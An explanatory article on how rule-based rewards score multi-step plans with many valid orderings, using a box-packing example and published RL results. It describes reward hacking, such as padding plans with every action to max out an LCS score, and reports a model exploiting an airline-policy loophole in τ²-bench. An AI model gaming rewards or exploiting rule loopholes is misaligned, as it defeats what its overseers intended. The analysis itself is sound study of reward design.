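# Rule-based rewards for multi-step plans when many plans are valid: how they are designed, gamed and checked

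## Why a correct plan is rarely the only correct plan

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes behaviour with a high reward more likely. This has worked well for large language models in mathematics and programming, and developers now also apply it to tasks whose answer is a plan, such as the steps of a household robot, a chain of calls to software tools, an itinerary or the path of a car. Unlike an arithmetic problem, such a task can have many correct answers, and a computer program has to score all of them, including plans that the program's author never thought of.

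Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it serves as a rule for choosing each action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out and that achieves the task's goal.

### How a policy learns from scored attempts

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the training loop. The policy attempts the same task several times, and its attempts differ because it samples its output from a probability distribution. A checker scores each attempt, and an optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. The loop doesn't need a worked solution for the policy to imitate. The policy learns from the scores of its own attempts, so training depends heavily on the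 checker.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way of turning these numbers into an update. For each task the trainer samples a group of *G* rollouts, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and computes an *advantage* for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts for each question, or 512 rollouts per step.

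If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *k* of the *G* rollouts succeed, the formula gives each success an advantage of √((*G*−*k*)/*k*) and each failure −√(*k*/(*G*−*k*)). In a group of eight with two successes, these are about +1.73 and −0.58. With seven successes, the advantage is only about +0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the one failure. The effect of a reward of 1 therefore depends on the rewards the other rollouts for the same task received.

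If all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true no matter how many of the rollouts were wrong. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving out the division weakens the signal from hard questions with only a few correct attempts. Both versions still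 compare each reward with the group mean.

### One sum, many plans

A task such as 17 + 25 has one answer, and a program can check a response against a stored 42. Even this kind of check can fail when the same answer is written differently. A checker that compares text will reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. A better program can fix this by converting the answers to a common form. But two plans that pass through different states of the world are different answers, so converting them to a common form would not make them match.

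He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoReasoning*, had to deal with both cases in a single system. For logic puzzles, an interpreter derived the correct answer and a program compared the model's output with it exactly. For planning problems they gave up exact comparison, because several valid plans can exist for one problem. They accepted any plan that passed a validator, a program that executes the plan in a formal model of the task and reports illegal steps and unmet goals. Where a problem asked for the cheapest plan, they computed the best possible cost and compared costs, so that even there the model did not have to reproduce one particular sequence. (He and colleagues used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but the problem of checking is the same.)

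The most obvious reason a task can have many correct plans is that its steps can often be done in more than one order. If a task consists of *k* independent subtasks, the agent can do them in *k*! orders, which is 6 for three subtasks, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. The count is higher still if the agent can switch between subtasks before finishing them. Two subtasks of two steps each can be done in two orders without switching and six with it. Planning researchers describe such a task with a *partial order*, which records only which steps must come before which. *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* calls any complete sequence that respects the partial order a *linearization*.

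A developer could then try to remove every unnecessary ordering constraint from one valid sequence. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) calls the result a deordering and reports that finding the one with the fewest constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large plans. Removing constraints until no more can be removed is much easier, but the result may depend on which are removed first. In an example from *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011), starting with the constraints on one action leaves three constraints, while starting with others leaves two. A deordering also covers only rearrangements of the same actions, but valid plans can contain different actions.

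Tools, for instance, can often stand in for one another. For *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs on 121 live tool servers and reduced each run to the effects a solution must produce and the tools that can produce them. Of 4,651 required effects, 15.5% could be produced by two or more interchangeable tools, and some by as many as twelve. The true share may well be higher, because the count includes only the alternatives listed when the benchmark was built. Their scoring fixes the order of two effects only where one depends on the other, and it tolerates extra calls. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) also allow for operations that commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. In some of their test tasks, one call feeds three independent calls and a last call combines the results, so the five calls have six valid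 orders.

A valid plan can also include detours. A robot may open a drawer, find it empty, close it again and still complete the task. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) treat detours as a matter of efficiency, which they measure separately from correctness by dividing the amount of information the final answer needed by the amount the agent gathered. A developer may reasonably want to discourage waste, but once harmless detours count as valid, the number of valid plans has no upper limit.

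Kim and colleagues call annotating every valid route prohibitively expensive, and *DynSTEER* (2026) observes that existing evaluators of agents' action sequences mostly rely on a single *reference plan*, one valid plan stored with the task as an example answer. The policy, however, produces varied plans. In *EmbodiedMind*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 15 plans for each household task and merged their shared beginnings into a tree, which had about ten separate end points on average. Not all of those plans were valid, but the figure gives an idea of how many different sequences a scoring program may have to score for one task.

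### Why developers score with rules, and what they give up

A *rule-based reward* is a score that a fixed program computes, without a trained model judging the output. In DeepSeek's simple version, one part checks the final answer, by comparing it with the correct answer for mathematics and by running test cases for code, and another part checks that the output has the required format.

One reason to prefer such rules is that they run quickly and need no human to grade each attempt, which matters when a single training step involves hundreds of rollouts. They also give identical scores to identical plans executed under identical conditions, and they involve no judge model that a policy could exploit. Guo and colleagues decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would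 have taken a lot of computing power. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), models that judge plans can also favor the longer of two action sequences, miss calls to tools that do not exist, and miss wrong argument values. A program that checks each tool name against a list will catch calls to nonexistent tools.

Relying on rules limits which tasks and plans developers can reward. Guo and colleagues concede that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. The limit is harder to notice in planning, because some rule is nearly always available. A person can usually recognise an unfamiliar route to the goal, but a program accepts it only if it happens to meet the conditions its author wrote. The reputation of rules for safety also needs some qualification. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Gupta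 and Joshi's survey supports this for rules that match answers, which mostly err by rejecting correct ones, but not for rules that test a stand-in for the real goal, as many rules for plans do.

### False rejects and false accepts

A reward is *misspecified* when it doesn't rank plans by how well they serve the task's real purpose. This can produce a *false reject*, a valid plan that the reward scores low, or a *false accept*, an invalid or harmful plan that the reward scores high. For rewards of 0 and 1, Gupta and Joshi define the corresponding rates as the share of correct responses that receive 0 and the share of incorrect responses that receive 1.

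Under GRPO, rejecting a valid plan can train the policy to avoid it. Suppose five of a group of eight rollouts are valid, but the rule recognises only two of them. A correct rule would have given all five an advantage of +0.77. The faulty rule gives the two recognised plans +1.73 and the other three −0.58, the same as the three real failures, so the update makes three good plans less likely. Kulkarni and colleagues blame this mechanism for the poor results of a reward that measured likeness to a reference plan. If the rule had recognised none of the five, all eight rollouts would have scored the same and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

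A false accept can do more harm than a false reject. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, a correct rule produces no update. If the rule accepts one of them by mistake, that plan gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1. If the policy can produce that kind of plan again, later groups will contain more of them. This is how reward hacking starts, in which a policy exploits a misspecified reward instead of doing the task.

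The practical effect of each kind of error is less certain. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code generation in which researchers flipped rewards at random, keeping the sum of the two error rates constant. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, against 20.8 with no errors. But a rule that penalizes a certain order of steps does so every time, so its errors do not average out as random ones do. For agents that act over many steps, Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers but no training studies, though Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of rewards comes close to being one.

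### The apple, the cup and the box

We can compare the scoring rules on a small task. A robot with one gripper has to put an apple and a cup into a box. The box starts closed, and the task does not require the robot to close it again. The reference plan is R, and four other plans differ from it in various ways.

| Plan | Actions | What happens | Would a person accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | open box, take apple, put apple, take cup, put cup | Both objects end up in the box | Yes |
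| A | open box, take cup, put cup, take apple, put apple | Both objects end up in the box | Yes |
| B | take apple, put apple, take cup, put cup | The box is still closed when the robot tries to put the apple in | No |
| C | open box, take apple, put apple, take cup, put cup, take apple | The cup is in the box and the apple is in the gripper | No |
| D | break lid, take apple, put apple, take cup, put cup | Both objects end up in a box with a broken lid | No |

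A person would accept A as readily as R, since nothing in the request favours the apple. If the robot needs an empty gripper to open the box, A and R are the only valid orders of R's five actions. A robot with two hands that needs only one free to open the box would have twelve valid orders. So the number of valid plans depends on facts about the robot that are not in the request.

Plan B is missing one action, and without it neither object can go in. Plan C contains all of R but still fails because its last action undoes part of the work. If the robot had then put the apple back, the plan would have been valid, though longer than necessary.

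Plan D is valid on a literal reading of the request, because the robot can carry it out and the apple and the cup end up where the person asked. A person would still reject it because of the lid, which the request did not mention. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what we want to achieve, not how. That advice fits plan A well. With plan D, the person also cares how the task is done, and a rule can account for that only if someone has thought to write it down.

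## Scoring a plan by comparing it with a reference plan

If a developer has a reference plan for every task, the simplest way to score a rollout is to compare its actions with those in the reference plan and reward the overlap. This needs no simulator or formal model of the task. *On-Policy Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Offline Reward for Multi-Step Embodied Planning* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares training times for household robots. Methods that ran each attempt in a simulator took 12 to 15 minutes per training update and 36 to 40 hours in total. With rewards computed from stored plans, an update took about 2 minutes and the whole run took 8 to 10 hours.

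Developers measure the overlap by counting the actions that match before the first difference, the actions that match position by position, the actions in the longest series that both plans contain in the same order, or all the actions that both plans contain in any order. These counts go from strictest to most lenient, so each is at least as large as the one before it. The final scores don't always follow this order, because some developers also subtract a penalty for length.

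### From matching prefixes to matching in any order

Let the reference plan have *n* actions, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and the policy's plan *m* actions, *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. A prefix rule compares them from the start and stops at the first difference. If *p* actions agree, the simplest score is *p*/*n*. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning*, a system that later papers call REBP, use a curve that pays more for later steps:

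$$R_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{p(p+1)}{n(n+1)}$$

With a reference plan of five actions, one correct action earns 0.07, two earn 0.20, three 0.40, four 0.67 and all five 1.00. REBP adds a format reward of up to 0.5: 0.125 for including the required sections, up to 0.125 for well-formed steps, and up to 0.25 for steps whose name and number match an entry in the list of allowed actions.

A plan whose first action differs from the reference plan's earns only the format reward. REBP reduces this problem by turning each reference plan into several training examples. In the first, the policy must produce the whole plan. In the second, it sees the scene after the first reference action and must produce the rest, and so on to the last action. This gave 43,898 examples from ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. The policy can therefore learn the late steps of a task before it has mastered the early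 ones. But every example starts somewhere along the reference plan, so the policy never practises finishing the task from a state that only a different valid plan would reach.

A position rule carries on after a mismatch. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, use one to train a planner that decides which software tools to call and in what order:

$$R_{\text{position}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(m,n)} \mathbf{1}[a_i = b_i]$$

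The term **1**[·] is 1 if the two tools are the same and 0 otherwise. PEARL's reward compares only the choice of tool, not the text that describes each step. Replacing one tool with another lowers the score by 1/*n*. Leaving a step out or adding one can lower it much more, because every later step moves to a different position. A robot that looks around the room and then carries out the reference plan perfectly may score zero. A surplus step at the end doesn't change the score, although the paper describes the rule as naturally penalising plans that are too long.

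The *longest common subsequence* (LCS) of two lists is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGPT-R1*, chose it because a robot can make an early mistake, recover and still complete the task, and a prefix rule gives no credit for the recovery. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the length of the LCS of the policy's first *i* actions and the reference plan's first *j*. Then

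$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i=0 \text{ or } j=0\\ L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if } a_i=b_j\\ \max\big(L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the reward is *L*(*m*, *n*)/*n*. If the latest two actions agree, the common series grows by one. If they differ, the program leaves out one or the other and keeps the better result. Here is the calculation for plan A from the apple and cup task, with the reference plan R along the top:

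| | open box | take apple | put apple | take cup | put cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| take cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| put cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| take apple | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| put apple | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives an LCS of 3, so plan A scores 3/5 = 0.6. The common series can be opening the box and dealing with the apple, or opening the box and dealing with the cup. It can't include steps for both objects, because the two plans handle them in opposite orders.

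The most lenient approach pairs up actions wherever they occur. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation*, used it to train RoboFarseer, a planner for real robots, in a framework called REVER. Each possible pair of steps gets a similarity of 0.3 if the verbs agree plus 0.7 if the objects agree. The program then looks for the *bipartite matching* with the highest total, meaning a way of pairing the steps of one plan with the steps of the other so that no step is used twice:

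$$R_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{\max(m,n)}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_i \text{Sim}(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}) - 0.1\,|m-n|$$

Here π stands for one such pairing. The formula takes the maximum over all pairings without enforcing order, although Bo and colleagues call the matching "ordered". The similarity test is also loose. Two objects count as similar if they are the same, if they belong to the same predefined group, or if one name contains the other. Read literally, the last condition makes "cup" similar to "cupboard".

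### Scoring the apple and the cup

The following table applies these rules to the five plans for the apple, the cup and the box. The results for the matching rule assume that the lid and the box count as different objects.

| Plan | Would a person accept it? | Prefix, *p*/*n* | Position | LCS/*n* | Any order, with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: the reference plan | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
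| A: cup first, then apple | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B: never opens the box | No | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C: takes the apple out again | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| D: breaks the lid | No | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The prefix and position rules give plan A only 0.2, although it is as good as R. On REBP's curve, A would get 0.07. The prefix and position rules do reject plan B, whereas LCS gives it 0.8 because it has four of the five expected actions in the right order. LCS therefore ranks B and C, which both fail, above A, which is valid. Plan D also scores higher than A.

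Training on this ranking can reinforce the wrong plan. Suppose a GRPO group of eight contains two copies of R, three of A and three of B. Under LCS the mean reward is 0.775, and the advantages are +1.44 for R, −1.12 for A and +0.16 for B. The update makes B more likely, although it never opens the box, and makes A, the valid alternative, less likely.

The problem grows with the number of objects. With ten objects, the reference plan has 21 actions. A plan that handles the same objects in reverse order matches only three of those actions in sequence and scores 0.14, while a plan that forgets to open the box scores 0.95 and achieves nothing. LCS measures how much of the reference text a plan reproduces, so leaving one action out of a long plan lowers the score only slightly, even if the plan fails without it.

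Plan C shows a different weakness, which is that surplus actions are not penalized. The score divides the LCS by the reference length, and an extra action can never reduce the LCS. A policy could exploit this by writing out the whole list of available actions *n* times. That plan is certain to contain the reference plan as a subsequence, so it would score 1.0. Liu and colleagues warn that simple matching rewards encourage a policy to generate more actions so that some match the expected ones, but their own reward has the same weakness. REBP deducts 0.25 for extra steps, but only in examples where the reference has a single action left.

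Dividing by the length of the longer plan would remove the benefit of padding but would not change how the score treats order. Plan C would then score 0.83, while A would still score 0.6 and B 0.8.

In this example, the matching rule ranks the plans correctly, with both valid plans at the top, because it ignores the order of actions. For the same reason, it gives 1.0 to R carried out backwards, which starts with putting the cup in the box and ends with opening the box. Its length penalty can lower the scores of valid plans too much. If the robot opens and closes a drawer before carrying out R, the plan has seven actions and scores 5/7 − 0.2 = 0.51, less than plan B.

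### Comparing the contents of tool calls

For tool calls the order is only part of the comparison. A call has a name, a set of parameters and a value for each parameter, and any of them can be wrong. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score each part separately. Let *G* be the set of reference calls for a step. The tool names earn up to 1 point, calculated as the number of names in both sets divided by the number in either set. Each reference call earns up to 1 more point for its parameter names, calculated in the same way, and 1 for every parameter value that is exactly right. The highest possible total is

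$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{g \in G} |\text{parameters of } g|$$

The program pairs the policy's calls with the reference calls in the way that gives the highest total *S*, and rescales the result:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{S}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

This part ranges from −3 to 3. A format reward of 0 or 1 is added to it, so the total reward ranges from −3 to 4.

Suppose the reference call transfers money and has two parameters, the account and the amount. The maximum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. A call with only the amount wrong earns 3 points, which gives a correctness reward of +1.5, while a rollout that makes no call gets −3. If the other rollouts in the group do worse, training makes the wrong transfer more likely. This partial credit helps a policy that is still learning to fill in parameters, but it does not reflect how much harm a wrong value would do.

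The pairing lets the policy make several calls within one step in any order. The order of the steps is less flexible, because the training data contains the expected calls for each step. If the reference looks up a flight and then a hotel, a policy that starts with the hotel scores low on that step, even if neither lookup depends on the other. It also scores low if it uses a different tool that would have returned the same information.

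Qian and colleagues report a 17% improvement over the original models and a 15% improvement over models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. They also found that splitting the reward into finer parts made learning more stable. Neither baseline was trained with a reward that runs the calls, so the comparison doesn't show whether such a reward would work better or worse than matching the reference plan.

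### What happened when researchers trained with these rewards

RoboGPT-R1 offers the most direct comparison of matching rules. Liu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text. They first gave it supervised fine-tuning on plans generated by a larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{LCS}}$$

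The format part checks that the answer has the required sections, that each step is well formed, and that each action's name matches its number. The numbers change from task to task so that the policy can't memorise them. The format reward started at about 0.95 and was close to 1.0 within about 20 training steps. After that, it hardly differed between rollouts, so nearly all the difference in reward between good and bad rollouts came from LCS. The average LCS reward rose from 0.30 to 0.80 during training.

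Liu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with either a step-by-step matching reward or REBP's prefix reward in place of LCS. They kept the model, data, training budget and format reward the same. They measured success on EB-ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks from the EmbodiedBench benchmark. The robot succeeds if it completes the task, whether or not its plan resembles a reference.

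| Reward | Average | Basic | Common sense | Complex instructions | Visual | Spatial | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.00% | 48% | 44% | 58% | 38% | 38% | 26% |
| Step by step | 43.67% | 52% | 56% | 54% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Prefix | 48.33% | 62% | 52% | 58% | 46% | 38% | 34% |
| LCS | 55.33% | 62% | 56% | 64% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

LCS did best, and its lead was largest on long tasks, where one early deviation loses a plan the most credit under the prefix rule. Step matching made results on long tasks worse. This fits the fact that an added or missing action pushes later steps out of position, and a longer plan has more of them.

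The size of the differences is less certain. Every score in the six categories is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 tasks per category. If so, the model trained with LCS completed eight more long tasks than the one trained with the prefix reward, and 21 more of the 300 tasks overall. The comparison gives one success rate for each reward and no spread across training runs, so some of the gap could be due to chance. The choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of reward. When Liu and colleagues kept LCS but used only the data from the supervised stage for reinforcement learning, the average rose only to 44.33%.

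REBP reached only 6% on long tasks, compared with 50% for RoboGPT-R1. Training with REBP's reward in RoboGPT-R1's set-up gave 34%, so much of the difference between the two systems must come from something other than the matching rule.

The gains were much smaller outside the training environment. On EB-Habitat, which has different scenes, objects and actions, RoboGPT-R1 had a success rate of 22%, compared with 14.67% for the original model and 57% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the basic tasks, where success rose from 34% to 64%. Success stayed at 18% on tasks with complex instructions and fell from 14% to 12% on spatial tasks.

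The results for REBP and its successor are similar. The 2025 system raised average success on EB-ALFRED from 21% after supervised fine-tuning to 35.6%, and reached 20% on EB-Habitat. Its successor, ORBIT (Wu and colleagues), uses the same prefix reward and rose from 57.3% to 72.4%, though that average leaves out long tasks. The reward added about 15 points in each case, so ORBIT's final score is higher mainly because it started higher.

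ORBIT also compared the curved prefix reward with the plain ratio *p*/*n* and with two rewards based on the similarity of text embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The curved prefix reward did best. The experiments did not include LCS, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues' result.

PEARL scored 56.5% on ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that need several tool calls, compared with 23.4% for a version without the planning reward and 46.2% for a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o solved 49.0% of the questions alone and 55.5% when it followed PEARL's plans. Position matching worked far better here than on household tasks, probably because the questions leave little room for different orders. They need about four calls on average, and one call often depends on the result of another.

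The evidence for the any-order matching reward is weaker. Bo and colleagues report that RoboFarseer beat the best baseline by more than 40% on open-ended planning, and that adding it to a robot's low-level controller improved success on long tasks by roughly 60%. These figures come from comparing complete systems, with their own training data and a monitor that checks whether each step is finished, so they don't measure how much the reward contributed.

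### Why an unfair comparison can still teach

Training with these rules helps even though they penalise valid plans, partly because many tasks leave less freedom than the apple and the cup. In one example from ORBIT's training data, the robot has to put a hand towel in a bin. The reference plan is to go to the towel holder, pick up the towel, go to the bin and put the towel in. There is only one object to move and each action depends on the one before, so there is hardly another sensible plan, and the reference is a fair standard.

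A matching reward should help most early in training and become less reliable as the policy improves, though none of these experiments tested this directly. Before any fine-tuning, RoboGPT-R1's base model completed 1.33% of the EB-ALFRED tasks. With a reward of 0 or 1 for success, nearly all its groups would consist of eight failures and produce no update. A matching reward would still score a plan with three correct steps higher than a plan with none. A weak policy's departures from the reference are also mostly mistakes, such as the wrong object or a forgotten step. If one departure in ten is a valid alternative, penalising departures is wrong a tenth of the time, and this rises to half if the policy improves until half its departures are valid.

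Some of the benefit comes from the reference plans themselves, whatever the reward. To check this, Wu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with further supervised fine-tuning of ORBIT's model on the same plans. Success on EB-ALFRED rose from 57.3% to 66.8%, well over half of the improvement from reinforcement learning. But on the unfamiliar EB-Habitat, supervised fine-tuning reached only 11.6%, compared with 22.4% for reinforcement learning and 14% for the untrained model. Scoring the model's own attempts seems to have taught it something more general than copying the reference plans did.

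Wu and colleagues also tested poor references by inserting irrelevant actions and needless trips into some of the reference plans. Success fell from 72.4% to 69.6% when they altered 10% of the plans and to 64.0% when they altered 20%, so training can tolerate some bad references. The experiment did not test how much the policy loses when its own plan differs from a good reference but is equally good.

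They offer a mathematical argument on that point. It limits how far the best policy under the prefix reward can be from the best policy under a reward for real success. The limit depends on the largest gap between the two rewards for any single plan:

$$\delta = \max\left\{1-\frac{p_{\min}(p_{\min}+1)}{n(n+1)},\; \frac{n-1}{n+1}\right\}$$

Here *p*_min is the shortest prefix that any successful plan shares with the reference. The first term covers successful plans that the prefix reward scores low, and the second covers failures that it scores high. The divergence between the two policies is then at most 2δ/β, where β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

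This guarantee is weak for tasks with many valid plans. Because plan A shares only its first action with R, δ is at least 0.93 for the apple and the cup. If any valid plan begins with a different action, δ is 1, the largest value it can take. A small β makes the limit even looser, and the published training settings set the explicit penalty to zero. The second term also assumes that a failed plan can't contain the whole reference, but plan C fails and does contain it. The assumption holds if a run stops as soon as the goal is met, as in Wu and colleagues' tests. But then plan C counts as a success, because the run ends before the robot takes the apple out again, so the tests can't detect that kind of padding.

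When selecting training data, ORBIT also discards a group if fewer than 10% of its rollouts receive full marks. With eight rollouts per task, it would discard every group in which the policy always chose plan A. If one rollout matched R and the other seven followed A, ORBIT would keep the group, and the update would make plan A less likely even though it is valid.

### Storing more plans, or accepting more orders

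An obvious repair is to store several reference plans for each task and keep the best score:

$$R = \max_j \; \text{score}(\text{plan}, \text{reference}_j)$$

With both R and A as reference plans, either order of the apple and the cup gets 1.0. But adding references can only raise scores, so it doesn't prevent false accepts. Plan B still gets 0.8 under LCS and plan C still gets 1.0. Adding references also quickly becomes expensive, since six objects can go into the box in 720 orders. EmbodiedMind criticizes REBP and REVER because even one reference plan per task is costly to annotate. A developer could add new plans that the policy finds during training, but would need some other way of knowing that they are valid.

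A program can instead store one plan together with the orderings that matter, as Kamiński and colleagues do when they fix the order of two effects only where one depends on the other. For the apple and the cup, it could require that the box is opened first and that the robot takes each object before putting it down. B fails this check, while R and A pass. Four other sequences also pass, including one that is impossible for a robot with one gripper, because it takes the apple and then the cup before putting either of them in the box.

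No partial order can exclude those four sequences and still accept both R and A. The robot must either put the apple down before taking the cup or put the cup down before taking the apple, and a partial order can't express that choice. The developer could treat taking an object and putting it down as a block that nothing may interrupt, or build an automaton, a small state machine that accepts every permitted sequence. Both approaches require knowing that the gripper holds one object at a time, which the reference plan doesn't state. A program that has this fact, along with what every other action requires and changes, can test a plan without comparing it with a reference.

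## Running the plan and scoring what it achieves

A developer who can run a plan can score it by its result rather than its wording. A program carries out the actions in a simulator, a test database or a set of software tools, then compares the result with the task's goal. A reward that depends only on this result is an *outcome reward*. The order of the actions, the choice of tools and any detours affect this reward only if they change the result.

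If the task is to answer a question, such as what the weather will be at the user's destination, the result is an answer, which the program compares with a stored one. If the task is to change something, such as by filling a box or cancelling an order, the result is a *state*, meaning all the facts the simulator or database records at the end.

### One stored end state, or a list of required facts

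Let *s*_T be the state after the last action. A strict rule requires it to equal a stored end state *s*\*. A looser rule requires only that it contain a set *G* of facts:

$$R_{\text{state}} = \mathbf{1}[s_T = s^*] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{facts}} = \mathbf{1}[G \subseteq s_T]$$

The first rule fixes every fact in the record, including those that nobody cares about. The second ignores everything outside the list.

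The stored state usually comes from a reference plan. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the term final-state evaluation for a method in which a reference sequence of tool calls determines the target state, and any other sequence that ends in that state counts as correct. The developer still needs one valid plan per task, but the policy's plan doesn't have to resemble it.

The best-known example of the strict rule comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, reads and changes a database through tools, and must follow the company's written rules. When the conversation ends, the program computes

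$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other products, but prefers whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 appear in its messages. It can look up anything along the way, because lookups don't change the database.

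This rule is fair only if the task has a single correct end state. If the instructions don't say how the customer wants to pay, for example, the simulated customer may choose different payment methods in different runs, and the final databases will differ. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the instruction until they found no ambiguity. For the shop, they ran each of the 115 tasks more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely or never solved.

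Despite this care, the airline test still contained mistakes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version that keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the removed tasks had the wrong passenger details in the stored answer. Others required the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's rules forbid it to cancel, so a policy trained on them would be rewarded for breaking the rules.

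### Scoring the apple and the cup by their end state

For the apple, the cup and the box, the list *G* has two entries: the apple is in the box, and the cup is in the box. The table adds a sixth plan, in which the robot carries out R and then closes the box.

| Plan | Would a person accept it? | Same end state as R | Both objects in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: the reference plan | Yes | 1 | 1 |
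| A: cup first, then apple | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| R, then close the box | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| B: never opens the box | No | 0 | 0 |
| C: takes the apple out again | No | 0 | 0 |
| D: breaks the lid | No | 0 if the state records the lid's condition, otherwise 1 | 1 |

Both rules score A the same as R, and both reject B and C, which leave at least one object outside the box. In the earlier group of two copies of R, three of A and three of B, matching by longest common subsequence favoured B over A. But with either outcome reward, R and A each get +0.77 and B gets −1.29, so the update favours the valid plans.

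The rules give conflicting results for the other two plans. The list of facts accepts D because the list has no entry for the lid. Comparing whole states can catch the broken lid, but it also rejects a plan in which the robot closes the box when it has finished.

### When several end states are acceptable

When a traveller asks for any hotel under a certain price, many end states are acceptable. A developer can store all of them if there are only a few, or write rules that check that a booking exists, the dates are right, and the price is below the limit. Checking conditions doesn't require a list of hotels, but someone has to decide which conditions matter.

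An airline task shows how the two kinds of check can contradict each other. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined a conversation in which a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow the agent to cancel. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, refused and offered a new booking on another date for $186, which the rules permit. The customer accepted. The task's two written conditions were that the agent must not cancel the old reservation and must not change its flight, and a new booking satisfies both. But the program also compared the whole database with a stored copy in which nothing had changed, so the agent would have scored 0 if it had made the booking. It passed only because the simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book.

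It isn't always clear whether such a rejection is a mistake. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the agent should refuse to change a basic economy flight. The model instead upgraded the cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flight, which the rules allowed for the new cabin. The test marked this as a failure, but Anthropic presents it as creative problem solving. Anthropic's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the behaviour loophole exploitation. The model stopped doing it once the instructions explained that the airline wanted to prevent changes by any means. Whether the original score was a false reject depends on what the airline meant, which can't be determined from the database.

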